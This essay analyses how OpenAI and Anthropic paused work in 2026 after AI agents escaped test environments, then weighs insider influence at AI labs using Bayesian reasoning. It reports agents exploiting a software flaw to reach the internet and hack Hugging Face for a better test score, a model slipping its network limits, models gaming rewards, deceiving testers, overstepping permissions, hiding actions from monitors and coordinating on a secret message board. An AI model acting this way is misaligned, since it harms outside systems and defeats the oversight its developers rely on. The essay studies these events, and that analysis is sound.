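In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test.

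Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It realized only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and told the public on July 21.

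Both companies then stopped various kinds of work. The dates and reasons below come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September details come from Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

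| Restraint | Began | Ended | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts outsiders' cyberattack tests of its unreleased models | Reportedly July 23 | By August 31 | Its models had entered real systems during tests |
| Anthropic pauses its higher-risk RL environments | After those incidents | Mostly by August 31 | The same incidents |
| OpenAI pauses RL training of models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later | It needed to secure its research systems |
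| OpenAI holds back its largest planned RL run | After the July attack | August 28 | It wanted stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment first |
| OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra | August 7 | Early September | Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI stops training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | A model in training had reached the internet |
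| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported September 28 | No date given | The model overstepped its permissions in internal tests |

July 23 is the least certain date, because Anthropic's post gives no start date for the halt. Anthropic began checking its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30 it reported finding three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems from an outside evaluator's test environment, where somebody had left internet access on by mistake. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident involving an Anthropic model.

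On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as their employers and Dario Amodei as a signatory. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI. The letter does not ask any company to stop work, and it describes the intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

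### Which causes came early enough

If Anthropic halted the outside tests on July 23, a letter published five days later can't have caused the halt. The concern behind the letter could have, since its more than a thousand signers were probably worried before they signed. The letter is also a poor measure of pressure from staff, because executives signed it and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The letter came early enough to have prolonged OpenAI's August restrictions, but OpenAI's posts about the restrictions don't mention it.

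Outside evaluators also became involved too late to have caused the first pause. OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. By July 29 it was working with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, on an independent assessment. They published their findings on August 26, and OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. The evaluators may therefore have influenced when that run restarted, though OpenAI says only that its new safety and security requirements were in place.

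The slowdown of Astra is the best evidence that an existing policy had influence. Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not directly trigger this decision, although it probably made everyone more cautious.

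The framework explains the two-week pause less well. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives exact dates for that pause, but if it began as soon as OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, it was over before August 7. OpenAI also said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Anthropic stopped some work even though it had dropped its pause commitment in February, and its August post does not cite the RSP as a reason.

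There is little public evidence that regulators influenced the pauses. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which suggests that nobody ordered the delay. News coverage posted by Rep. Lieu's office shows that legislators were also calling for new rules, including an AI Kill Switch Act. A bill can influence a company before it passes, as SB 1047 may have done. Evidence of such influence here would be internal discussion of the bill among the executives who approved the pauses, which outsiders would not expect to see.

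Legal exposure is a stronger candidate. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A lawyer with no interest in catastrophic risk would have told OpenAI to cut its agents off from the internet at once, and OpenAI did restrict the runs with internet access first. Commercial interest also helps explain what OpenAI did not pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

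OpenAI later began to require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Safety staff would have had more reason than lawyers to insist on these measures, though executives might have accepted them simply to avoid another attack.

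Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The statement is weak evidence, because a company would rather appear prudent than frightened. In its own post of August 18, OpenAI named the attack and Astra's abilities as the two developments that made the work more urgent.

The attack and the safety staff may both have been necessary for a pause as long as two weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with no safety staff would have paused for 4 days after the attack to close the security gap, that safety staff without an attack would have obtained no pause, and that the two together produced 14 days. The attack's but-for effect is then 14 days and the staff's is 10, which adds up to 24 days of credit for a 14-day pause. Shapley values would divide the 14 days, with 9 for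 the attack and 5 for the staff. Much of the dispute between reformists and abolitionists is about how long a company without safety staff would have paused. An abolitionist who thinks that lawyers and embarrassed executives would have paused for 14 days anyway gives the staff no but-for credit.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence that safety staff had influence, because it followed internal tests rather than a public failure by that model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what testers had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She also described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits, so what the safety team asked for could make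 the product less useful.

Commercial motives could still explain part of this decision. Customers would have disliked the model's faults too, and OpenAI had disclosed another escape only three days before the news that it had shelved the model. Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not abandon this line of models.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with other companies could show whether an incident alone is enough to cause a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. If Google, Meta and xAI had incidents as serious as OpenAI's and kept training, something besides the incidents must have mattered at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it is unclear how serious the other companies' incidents were or how much each company slowed down. OpenAI called its incident unprecedented,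 so milder ones elsewhere might not have justified a pause.

Companies can also pause without saying so at the time. In the August 19 Axios article, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anyone comparing the companies on August 19 would probably have thought Anthropic had not paused training, and could have made the same mistake about Google, Meta or xAI.

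Support for slowing down does not distinguish the companies well either. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety signed the letter. The Next Web's list of signatories' employers does not include xAI, which would fit the company's very small safety staff. But signing a letter to the government commits a company to nothing, so it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to its own incident.

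### What insiders had prepared

Reformists can argue that an incident leads to a long pause only if people inside the company can recognize the danger and have the authority to stop work. OpenAI already had a danger threshold to apply to Astra and a safety team to test GPT-6.1. After the July attack, it also gave its safety, security and research teams a rule for the most serious alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

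September provides some evidence that these arrangements worked. On September 20 a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, whereas in July the company took a week to learn what its agents had done. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, which was too slow if the 30-minute rule applied. It also began its broader pause that day, five days before disclosing the escape. This counts against the claim that companies stop only once a failure is public, though OpenAI might have been less strict without the July scandal.

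Anthropic's conduct before July is even better evidence. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as loopholes that reward cheating. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of engineers as news from August, which makes the transfer look like a response to the July incidents.

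Anthropic had commercial reasons for some of this work, but a company concerned only with that quarter's sales would have been reluctant to stop developing most new features. No public failure had forced Anthropic to act, so these measures support the reformist case more strongly than anything either company did after July 21.

Anthropic also tried to find out what would have happened without its cleanup by training a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents.

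This experiment is a rare attempt to observe part of a baseline directly, but it probably overstates the danger. A company that skipped the cleanup would have mixed the flawed environments with many sound ones, and it might have noticed the cheating for commercial reasons and later fixed some of the flawed environments. The cleanup also did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic admits that it had overlooked evaluations in its security work, especially those run by outsiders, and it found the incidents only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to look.

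### Twenty-five days

An abolitionist can reply that OpenAI's safety staff had built tools that the company did not fully use until its agents had attacked somebody. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had switched them off for the test. Its monitoring did not cover every run in which models could use tools. In a post that July about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI said that the model often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared an improvised message board, and that it detected the board only after the attack.

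Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Training stopped after the attack, not after such warnings, which is a good reason not to give insiders all the credit. It is a weaker reason to give them none, because a warning that executives ignored in June may have helped them decide what to do in July.

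The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 14 and 11 days, and each covered only part of its work. It put its largest planned run on hold for less than six weeks, if the hold began on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model within days. Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed the release by about four weeks, strengthened safeguards and tightened limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

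Abolitionists can add that OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood announced the findings of a pilot review on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed. The flaws they had found in the review, earlier in the year, included one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

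The risk-awareness equilibrium predicts that restraint will fade as people forget an incident, but too little time has passed since July to tell whether it has. OpenAI resumed training in October, while Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30. Anthropic's decision suggests that at least one company was still willing to accept a serious commercial cost four months after the attack.

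On October 1, the day training resumed, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals raise more doubt about how long insiders will keep their influence there. Forlini (2026) says in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. A comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also credits the three with central roles in the July letter and in efforts to agree on a monitoring standard across companies.

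Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni gives a similar account, while Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for safety advocacy. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also says it agrees with their recommendations and still intends to bring in outside evaluators, as Altman promised on September 12.

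Public evidence does not settle who is right. If OpenAI dismissed the three because their work constrained the company, then insiders had some influence, and OpenAI reduced that influence once the crisis had eased. If the three mishandled sensitive information, the dismissals are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent. Either way, METR lost its main technical contact, and the three say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

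### Incidents that outsiders had not noticed

The two camps would make different predictions about a serious incident that stayed secret. OpenAI nearly had one in July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed revoking. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realized that it was looking at the same incident. OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack about a week late even if Hugging Face had said nothing publicly. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would then have paused training for two weeks or quietly repaired the flaw.

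OpenAI's later review could help answer this, because by late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. For each incident, an investigator could record when OpenAI's staff first noticed it, when, if ever, they restricted work because of it, and when outsiders found out. Reformists would expect many restrictions to come before outsiders knew. If staff had usually noticed the activity and carried on until the July scandal, the abolitionist reading would be much stronger. These records would include incidents that never made the news but omit any that the review missed.

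Records of the pauses would help too. A message from before July in which safety staff asked for better monitoring of evaluations, and a manager refused because of the cost, would show that they lacked authority when it mattered. Evidence that executives wanted to resume after four days and safety staff held out for two weeks would be nearly conclusive support for the reformist reading.

It would also matter whether OpenAI wrote its conditions for resuming work before anyone chose a date. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. One would expect this if test results decided when training resumed, but executives could also have picked October 1 in advance and fitted the tests into the time available. A planned restart that OpenAI postponed because its agents were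 still getting out would be much better evidence that test results could change the schedule.

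## How far a mixed record should move each camp

Internal messages could show who decided when OpenAI would resume training, but a reader would still have to work out how much that should change her view of engagement as a whole. Bayesian updating gives the answer in odds:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if reformists are right ÷ probability of the evidence if abolitionists are right).

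The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favors the reformists, a ratio below 1 favors the abolitionists, and a ratio of 1 should not change either camp's view.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record as mixed as this one had a probability of 0.5 if reformists are right and 0.4 if abolitionists are right. Seeing that record multiplies the odds that reformists are right by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. A reformist who was 70 percent confident goes from odds of 2.33 to 2.92, which is 74 percent. Someone who gave the reformist view only 20 percent moves to 24 percent, so the two are still 50 points apart even though both have reasoned correctly.

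The likelihood ratio is close to 1 because both camps expected something like this. Reformists didn't expect executives to grant every request, and abolitionists never denied that companies adopt cheap safeguards, especially ones that help sell the product. Any detailed history is improbable, so it doesn't matter that nobody in 2023 could have predicted this one. An event should change a reader's mind by much only if her own camp would have found it much more surprising than the other camp would.

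### Ten cases that are worth two

Ten independent cases, each with a ratio of 1.25, would multiply the odds by 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3. If the ten cases overlap so much that they carry only as much information as two independent cases, they would multiply the odds by 1.25², or 1.6.

| Starting belief in the reformist view | After one case | After ten independent cases | After ten cases worth two |
|---|---|---|---|
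| 70% | 74% | 96% | 78% |
| 20% | 24% | 70% | 28% |

A skeptic who wrongly treats the cases as independent will become a reformist. To avoid this, she has to ask how probable each new case was given the ones she has already counted. Suppose that, given OpenAI's two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face, its decision to hold its largest planned run has a probability of 0.9 if reformists are right and 0.88 if abolitionists are. The two probabilities are close because the same executives made both decisions in response to the same attack, so the second decision has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02.

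Most of the cases in this debate overlap in a similar way. Much of what outsiders know about the RSP's effects comes from Karnofsky's testimony, and companies copy one another's policies. Abolitionists' cases overlap too, since the Superalignment pledge, the exit terms and the dismissals of October 2026 all come from one company under one chief executive. They are therefore much weaker evidence about the industry than three broken promises at three companies would be.

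A simple precaution is to group cases by what they have in common and give each group a single ratio. For the same reason, the most useful new case is one unlike those already counted. We would learn more from a costly safety decision at Google or Meta that didn't follow a recent scandal than from another pause at OpenAI.

### Four claims inside one thesis

Reformists often defend several claims at once. The most modest is that engagement changed something companies do. A bolder claim is that it led them to make large sacrifices. The reformist case also requires the benefits of engagement to exceed any harm from speeding up AI. Many reformists also hope that engagement will still work when the stakes are highest, such as when a company must choose between shutting down its most valuable model and risking a catastrophe.

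Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that engagement changed some conduct. If it did, she gives a 60 percent chance that it changed costly conduct. If both are true, she gives a 50 percent chance that the benefits exceeded the harm, and if all three are true, a 40 percent chance that engagement will hold under the highest stakes. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 11 percent. Proof that engagement changed some conduct would raise this only to 12 percent. More examples like Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers would therefore barely change her estimate, because they support the claim she already considers most likely.

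Not every reformist needs all four claims. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary policies could keep risks low, so his case mainly requires that engagement changes some company conduct and does more good than harm. An abolitionist who proves that companies will give way under extreme pressure therefore refutes more ambitious reformists, but not Karnofsky.

The record provides fairly good evidence about the claim on ordinary conduct, because plans, dates and witnesses bear on it directly. It provides only partial evidence about the claim on costly conduct, because that claim also depends on how long companies without safety staff would have paused after the same incidents.

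Comparing benefits with acceleration is much harder. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise very capable AI, raised the issue in the comments under *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of how safety researchers advanced AI. Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples of acceleration but thinks Ngo takes the lack of benefits for granted. He points out that today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out their reasoning in language people can monitor, and that they are useful for work that nobody can score automatically. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

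AI systems' reasoning is probably readable in large part because developers built the systems from language models. Safety researchers can claim credit for that readability only if they also accept blame for speeding up the development of language models, and we can't tell from the record alone whether language models were coming anyway.

No past event directly tests whether engagement will work when the stakes are highest. Successes at lower stakes are some evidence that it will, but they may not carry over. Marks expects employees to lose influence rapidly as AI systems do more of the research, since a company that needs its staff less has less reason to listen to them. But executives may listen more once the danger is obvious to everyone, as some did after July.

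### Predictions from 2023

People who estimate likelihoods after the event can easily choose numbers that suit them, so predictions made beforehand are especially valuable. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the RSP, made several in 2023, when no other company had published such a policy. He called these policies "pauses done right" because they would state when a company must stop and what would allow it to resume.

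Hubinger described a scenario in which other companies adopted similar policies, governments used them as the basis for strict laws, and researchers learned to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Any company that built a potentially dangerous model would then have to show that it understood the model or stop scaling until it could. He presented this as one way for things to go well and said he did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. The parts that did not happen therefore count against him less than failed forecasts would.

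Hubinger was right that other companies would follow if people pressed them. The laws came too, but none of the American ones requires a company to stop scaling until it understands its models. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause before anyone had tested it. A reader who later revisited his argument praised him for foreseeing the spread of the policies, but thought he had been too optimistic about what they could enforce and had blurred the difference between a company's voluntary policy and a law.

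One reason Hubinger gave for optimism was that companies would sign strict conditions for future models fairly easily, because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. This now looks more like a warning, because the same reasoning implies that companies will want to escape those conditions once the models arrive and the profits are real.

His critics did well on several points. One critic could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to, because the company could meet its own conditions by improving security, keeping up its tests and publishing a document about the next safety level. The same critic feared that governments would copy the approach and let companies continue until somebody proved that a model was dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it was safe. Another critic, who defended the Future of Life Institute's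 call for a pause, warned that competition would push a company to avoid pausing and to end any pause quickly. OpenAI's two short training pauses in 2026 are consistent with that warning, but also with a company that fixed its problems promptly.

The critics made fewer testable predictions than it may seem. The first critic mostly described what Anthropic's policy allowed, and granted that the company might still choose a long pause. Such a description can be correct whatever the company then does.

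In 2023 a prediction market made a testable forecast, giving a 35 percent chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month because of its security commitments. Suppose reformists accepted this figure and abolitionists put the chance at 5 percent. A pause would have multiplied the odds in favor of the reformist view by 7, raising a reformist's confidence in it from 70 to 94 percent. Anthropic has described no such pause before it activated ASL-3. If there was none, the odds are multiplied by 0.65 ÷ 0.95, or 0.68, and her confidence falls to 61 percent. This 9-point loss is smaller than the 24 points she would have gained from a pause because she, too, thought a pause was unlikely.

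Reformists also disagreed with one another. Hubinger hoped the policies would force companies to stop, while Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. Suppose a reformist had split her 70 percent equally between the view that the policies would bind companies and the view that they would mainly help managers get safeguards built. In the actual record, safeguards improved but no policy stopped a company for long. That record might have a probability of 0.1 on the first view, 0.5 on the second, and 0.4 if abolitionists are right.

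| View | Before | Probability of the record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies will bind companies | 35% | 0.1 | 11% |
| Policies will help managers | 35% | 0.5 | 53% |
| Abolitionists are right | 30% | 0.4 | 36% |

Her total confidence in the reformist view falls from 70 to 64 percent. If she forgets that she expected the policies to bind, she will use 0.5 for the whole reformist camp and wrongly conclude that her confidence should rise to 74 percent. Writing down that expectation beforehand would prevent the mistake.

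### Views that fit every outcome

A defender of the RSP told the first critic that a company can avoid a pause by meeting its safety standard in time, and so has a reason to hurry. This is a sensible account of incentives. But someone who counts a pause as proof that the policy works, and no pause as proof that the company hurried to meet the standard, will never find evidence against the policy.

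Abolitionists can make the same mistake. If a company refuses a safeguard, they can say it puts profit first. If it adopts the safeguard, they can say it wants to look respectable, and if it stops training, that it fears the courts. Each explanation may be true in some cases, but someone who has all three ready in advance learns nothing from what the company does.

A company's adoption of a safeguard and its refusal cannot both favor the same camp, because the probabilities each camp gives to the two outcomes must add up to 1. Suppose reformists gave adoption a 70 percent chance and abolitionists gave it 50 percent. Adoption would then favor the reformists by 1.4 to 1. Refusal would favor the abolitionists by 5 to 3, since they gave it a 50 percent chance and the reformists gave it only 30. If both camps gave adoption the same probability, neither outcome would move either camp.

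Both views become testable once their holders make specific predictions. A defender of the RSP could predict that companies with strict policies will finish their safeguards earlier than equally capable companies without them. An abolitionist who thinks companies adopt safeguards for publicity could predict that they will weaken them once reporters lose interest.

Some people have accepted this kind of risk. Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, and wants to describe precisely how it happens. He has said that if he fails, that should count significantly against the concept. A recent argument for shifting effort from research to regulation also includes the prediction that, without enforcement, safety research slows down only the careful companies, which will then fall behind as reckless rivals use their better models to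 build still better ones. Its author conceded that the leading companies were about equally capable at the time, despite their differences on safety. If the careful companies have still kept up in a few years, the argument will look much weaker.

### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Two honest people can change their views in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that this can be rational when the evidence depends on something besides the question in dispute and the two people hold different beliefs about that other thing.

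Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause is a good example. Suppose we want to know whether insiders have real influence over the company. Influential insiders would want to drop the commitment if a pause by one company would backfire, as Karnofsky believes, but would fight to keep it if such a pause would help. The table gives invented probabilities that the company withdraws the commitment.

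| | A lone pause would backfire | A lone pause would help |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders have influence | 60% | 10% |
| Insiders have no influence | 30% | 30% |

A reader who is 90 percent sure that a lone pause would backfire expects influential insiders to bring about a withdrawal 55 percent of the time (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10). She expects a withdrawal 30 percent of the time without influential insiders, so the ratio between the two is 1.8. A second reader, who is 90 percent sure that a lone pause would help, expects influential insiders to bring about a withdrawal 15 percent of the time, so his ratio is 0.5. If her confidence that insiders are influential started at 70 percent and his at 20, the withdrawal raises hers to 81 and lowers his to 11.

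Neither camp has made an error, and repeating the facts of the withdrawal to each other won't bring them closer. They need evidence about what happens when one company pauses alone, such as whether its competitors slow down or speed up.

A background belief can also affect how much someone changes their mind without affecting the direction. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo lowered his opinion of an organization called Resolution as a place for open-ended thinking about alignment, after events he connected with the loss of academic freedom. He did so partly because he thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work. Someone who sees alignment as a purely mathematical problem could agree with him about the events but lower her opinion much less.

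Biased reading of evidence can look the same from outside, but a biased reader chooses her likelihoods after she sees what happened, or examines evidence closely only when she dislikes it. One check is to ask what she would have said if Anthropic had kept its commitment. If she trusts the insiders more after the withdrawal, she should have trusted them less if the commitment had stayed in place. If she would have counted that in their favor too, she is protecting her conclusion.

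Counting the same belief twice is a subtler error. An abolitionist who thinks companies lie about safety may reasonably ignore a company's report of its own success. But she can't then treat the report as further evidence that companies lie, unless a lying company would be more likely than an honest one to publish it.

Ngo is frank about his own past bias. While writing *What just happened?*, he reread an old post about the safety community's reluctance to criticize AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls Sam Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by reducing an overhang of spare computing power. Ngo stopped taking this argument at face value only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. The plan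 was strong evidence that Altman's concern was not sincere, because someone worried about spare computing power would be unlikely to propose it.

Ngo has also shifted his view in the other direction. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised an early paper on training models with human feedback. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to think the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the researchers' attempt to measure how the method breaks down when pushed too far, so the praise is weaker evidence about the method itself.

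### Karnofsky's margins and Ngo's doubts

Karnofsky wants to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden on the business. He doesn't value commercial goals for their own sake, but he expects burdensome rules that achieve little to backfire. He thinks staff will follow the letter of such rules and ignore their purpose, safety-minded people will spend their time on compliance, and other colleagues will start to resent safety work in general. His approach requires estimating how much each measure would reduce risk.

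Ngo distrusts such estimates because an employee can nearly always imagine a future in which her project helps. He compares her to an investor who agrees that the stock market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. That plan depends on what other investors do, and many of them have the same plan.

Ngo proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. Others may copy them or take their choice as permission, and he thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. People who followed this rule would be much less willing to join a harmful organization in the hope of limiting the harm. He also wants individuals to state publicly which assumptions their decisions depend on, and to say so when those assumptions turn out to be wrong. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention to keep Anthropic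 from advancing capabilities, staff and outsiders would have found it easier to respond when the company began advancing them.

The most serious problem for Karnofsky is that estimating the effect of each small improvement can miss what many of them do together. Ngo imagines a movement in 1905 that wants to prevent a world war. Some of its leaders take jobs improving the aim of weapons, because accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders. The improved weapons attract huge investment, and the arms race speeds up. Each engineer can still truthfully say that his own adjustment saves civilians, but the movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who simply like the work. Marks himself had suggested comparing safety researchers at AI companies to weapons engineers, though he called the comparison contentious.

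The most serious problem for Ngo is that his own claim, that safety researchers achieved the opposite of what they wanted, depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One commenter asked whether alignment is really worse, at today's level of capability, than it would be if the safety community had never existed, and thought it was probably better. Ngo replies that he doesn't claim to know whether the harms exceeded the benefits. He is criticizing reasoning that anyone can check, such as the first version of Christiano's defense of RLHF, which did not mention ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of how people argued, but it can't show that they should have stayed out of the companies.

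Ngo's rule about choosing for many others corrects the common mistake of imagining only one's own absence, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because people who use it must still predict what a coordinated choice would lead to. Another commenter imagined that everyone concerned about the danger had kept away from AI development for 15 years. Other companies and universities would have continued more slowly, no chief executive would have warned the public about extinction, and anybody who took such a warning to the Senate would have looked like a complete outsider. Someone who finds this plausible can follow Ngo's rule and conclude that concerned people should join.

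Ngo also suggests treating any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalization, unless the speaker has shown integrity, for example by criticizing an employer. To see how far to take this, suppose 95 percent of insiders would defend their work if it had helped, and 80 percent would defend it if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a listener should mostly ignore an insider's defense. But she should not count it as evidence that the work did harm, because people defend useful work at least as often as useless work. She can also check the argument itself, whoever makes it.

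Rationalizations might be right most of the time. The psychologist Fiery Cushman has argued something similar, on the grounds that the habit of rationalizing must have evolved because it was useful. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) replies that its usefulness depends on the subject, and that it is unlikely to be useful in many important ones. The effect of one's own career on AI risk is probably among the worst subjects for it, because people never see what would have happened if they had taken a different job.

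Some of what Ngo calls rationalization may be ordinary disagreement. One of his readers pointed out that people who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about speeding up AI, since better systems would also speed up that research. They could be wrong about this without deceiving themselves.

### The next hire and the next grant

The credit that past engagement deserves can differ greatly from the value of engaging now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engagement before 2023 produced 10 units of safety but also sped up AI, which did 15 units of harm. Nobody can undo that harm now. A researcher who joins a company today might add 1 unit of safety and 0.3 units of harm, so hiring her does 0.7 units of net good even though the overall record is negative. If she could do 0.9 units of net good at an outside testing organization, she should go there instead.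 Conversely, early staff may have achieved a great deal while one more person would add almost nothing.

Marks thinks the second situation describes Anthropic in one respect, because the company already has many capabilities researchers who care about safety and another would have little extra influence. He has found its leaders generally reasonable when safety staff ask for things, though he says they may have fooled him. He considers better evidence of risk more useful than more pressure. He thinks speeding up a favored company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and he would much rather people joined METR, Redwood Research, a government testing institute or a company's own safety team. Another commenter thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would do a lot more good working for an outside or government evaluator.

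The past still matters when the next hire would follow the same strategy. Marks says he would have made many of Christiano's choices in Christiano's place. He accepts that he should change course if those choices made things worse, and he refuses to argue that this time will be different. A better estimate of RLHF's effect on the world would therefore give him a reason to keep or leave his job.

Funders can borrow a test from Marks, who asks whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know the results of his research. If so, he probably isn't doing the work mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits that he has been publishing less, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable, and that this may be a bad sign.

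Substitution matters to funders too. One commenter argued that companies eventually deal with any visible problem that hurts business, so donors should support work on less visible dangers. Another replied that a problem can be visible enough for a company to work on but not alarming enough for the world to stop until someone solves it. In that case, an early solution would still be worth having.

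A change of a few points in someone's confidence affects her decision only if it crosses the threshold for choosing differently. Suppose that joining a company does 1 unit of good if reformists are right and 2 units of harm if they are wrong. She should join only if she is more than two-thirds confident in the reformist view. Moving from 20 to 24 percent, or from 70 to 74, would not change her decision. But the reformist who had put half her confidence in binding policies should have fallen to 64 percent, so she should turn down the job.
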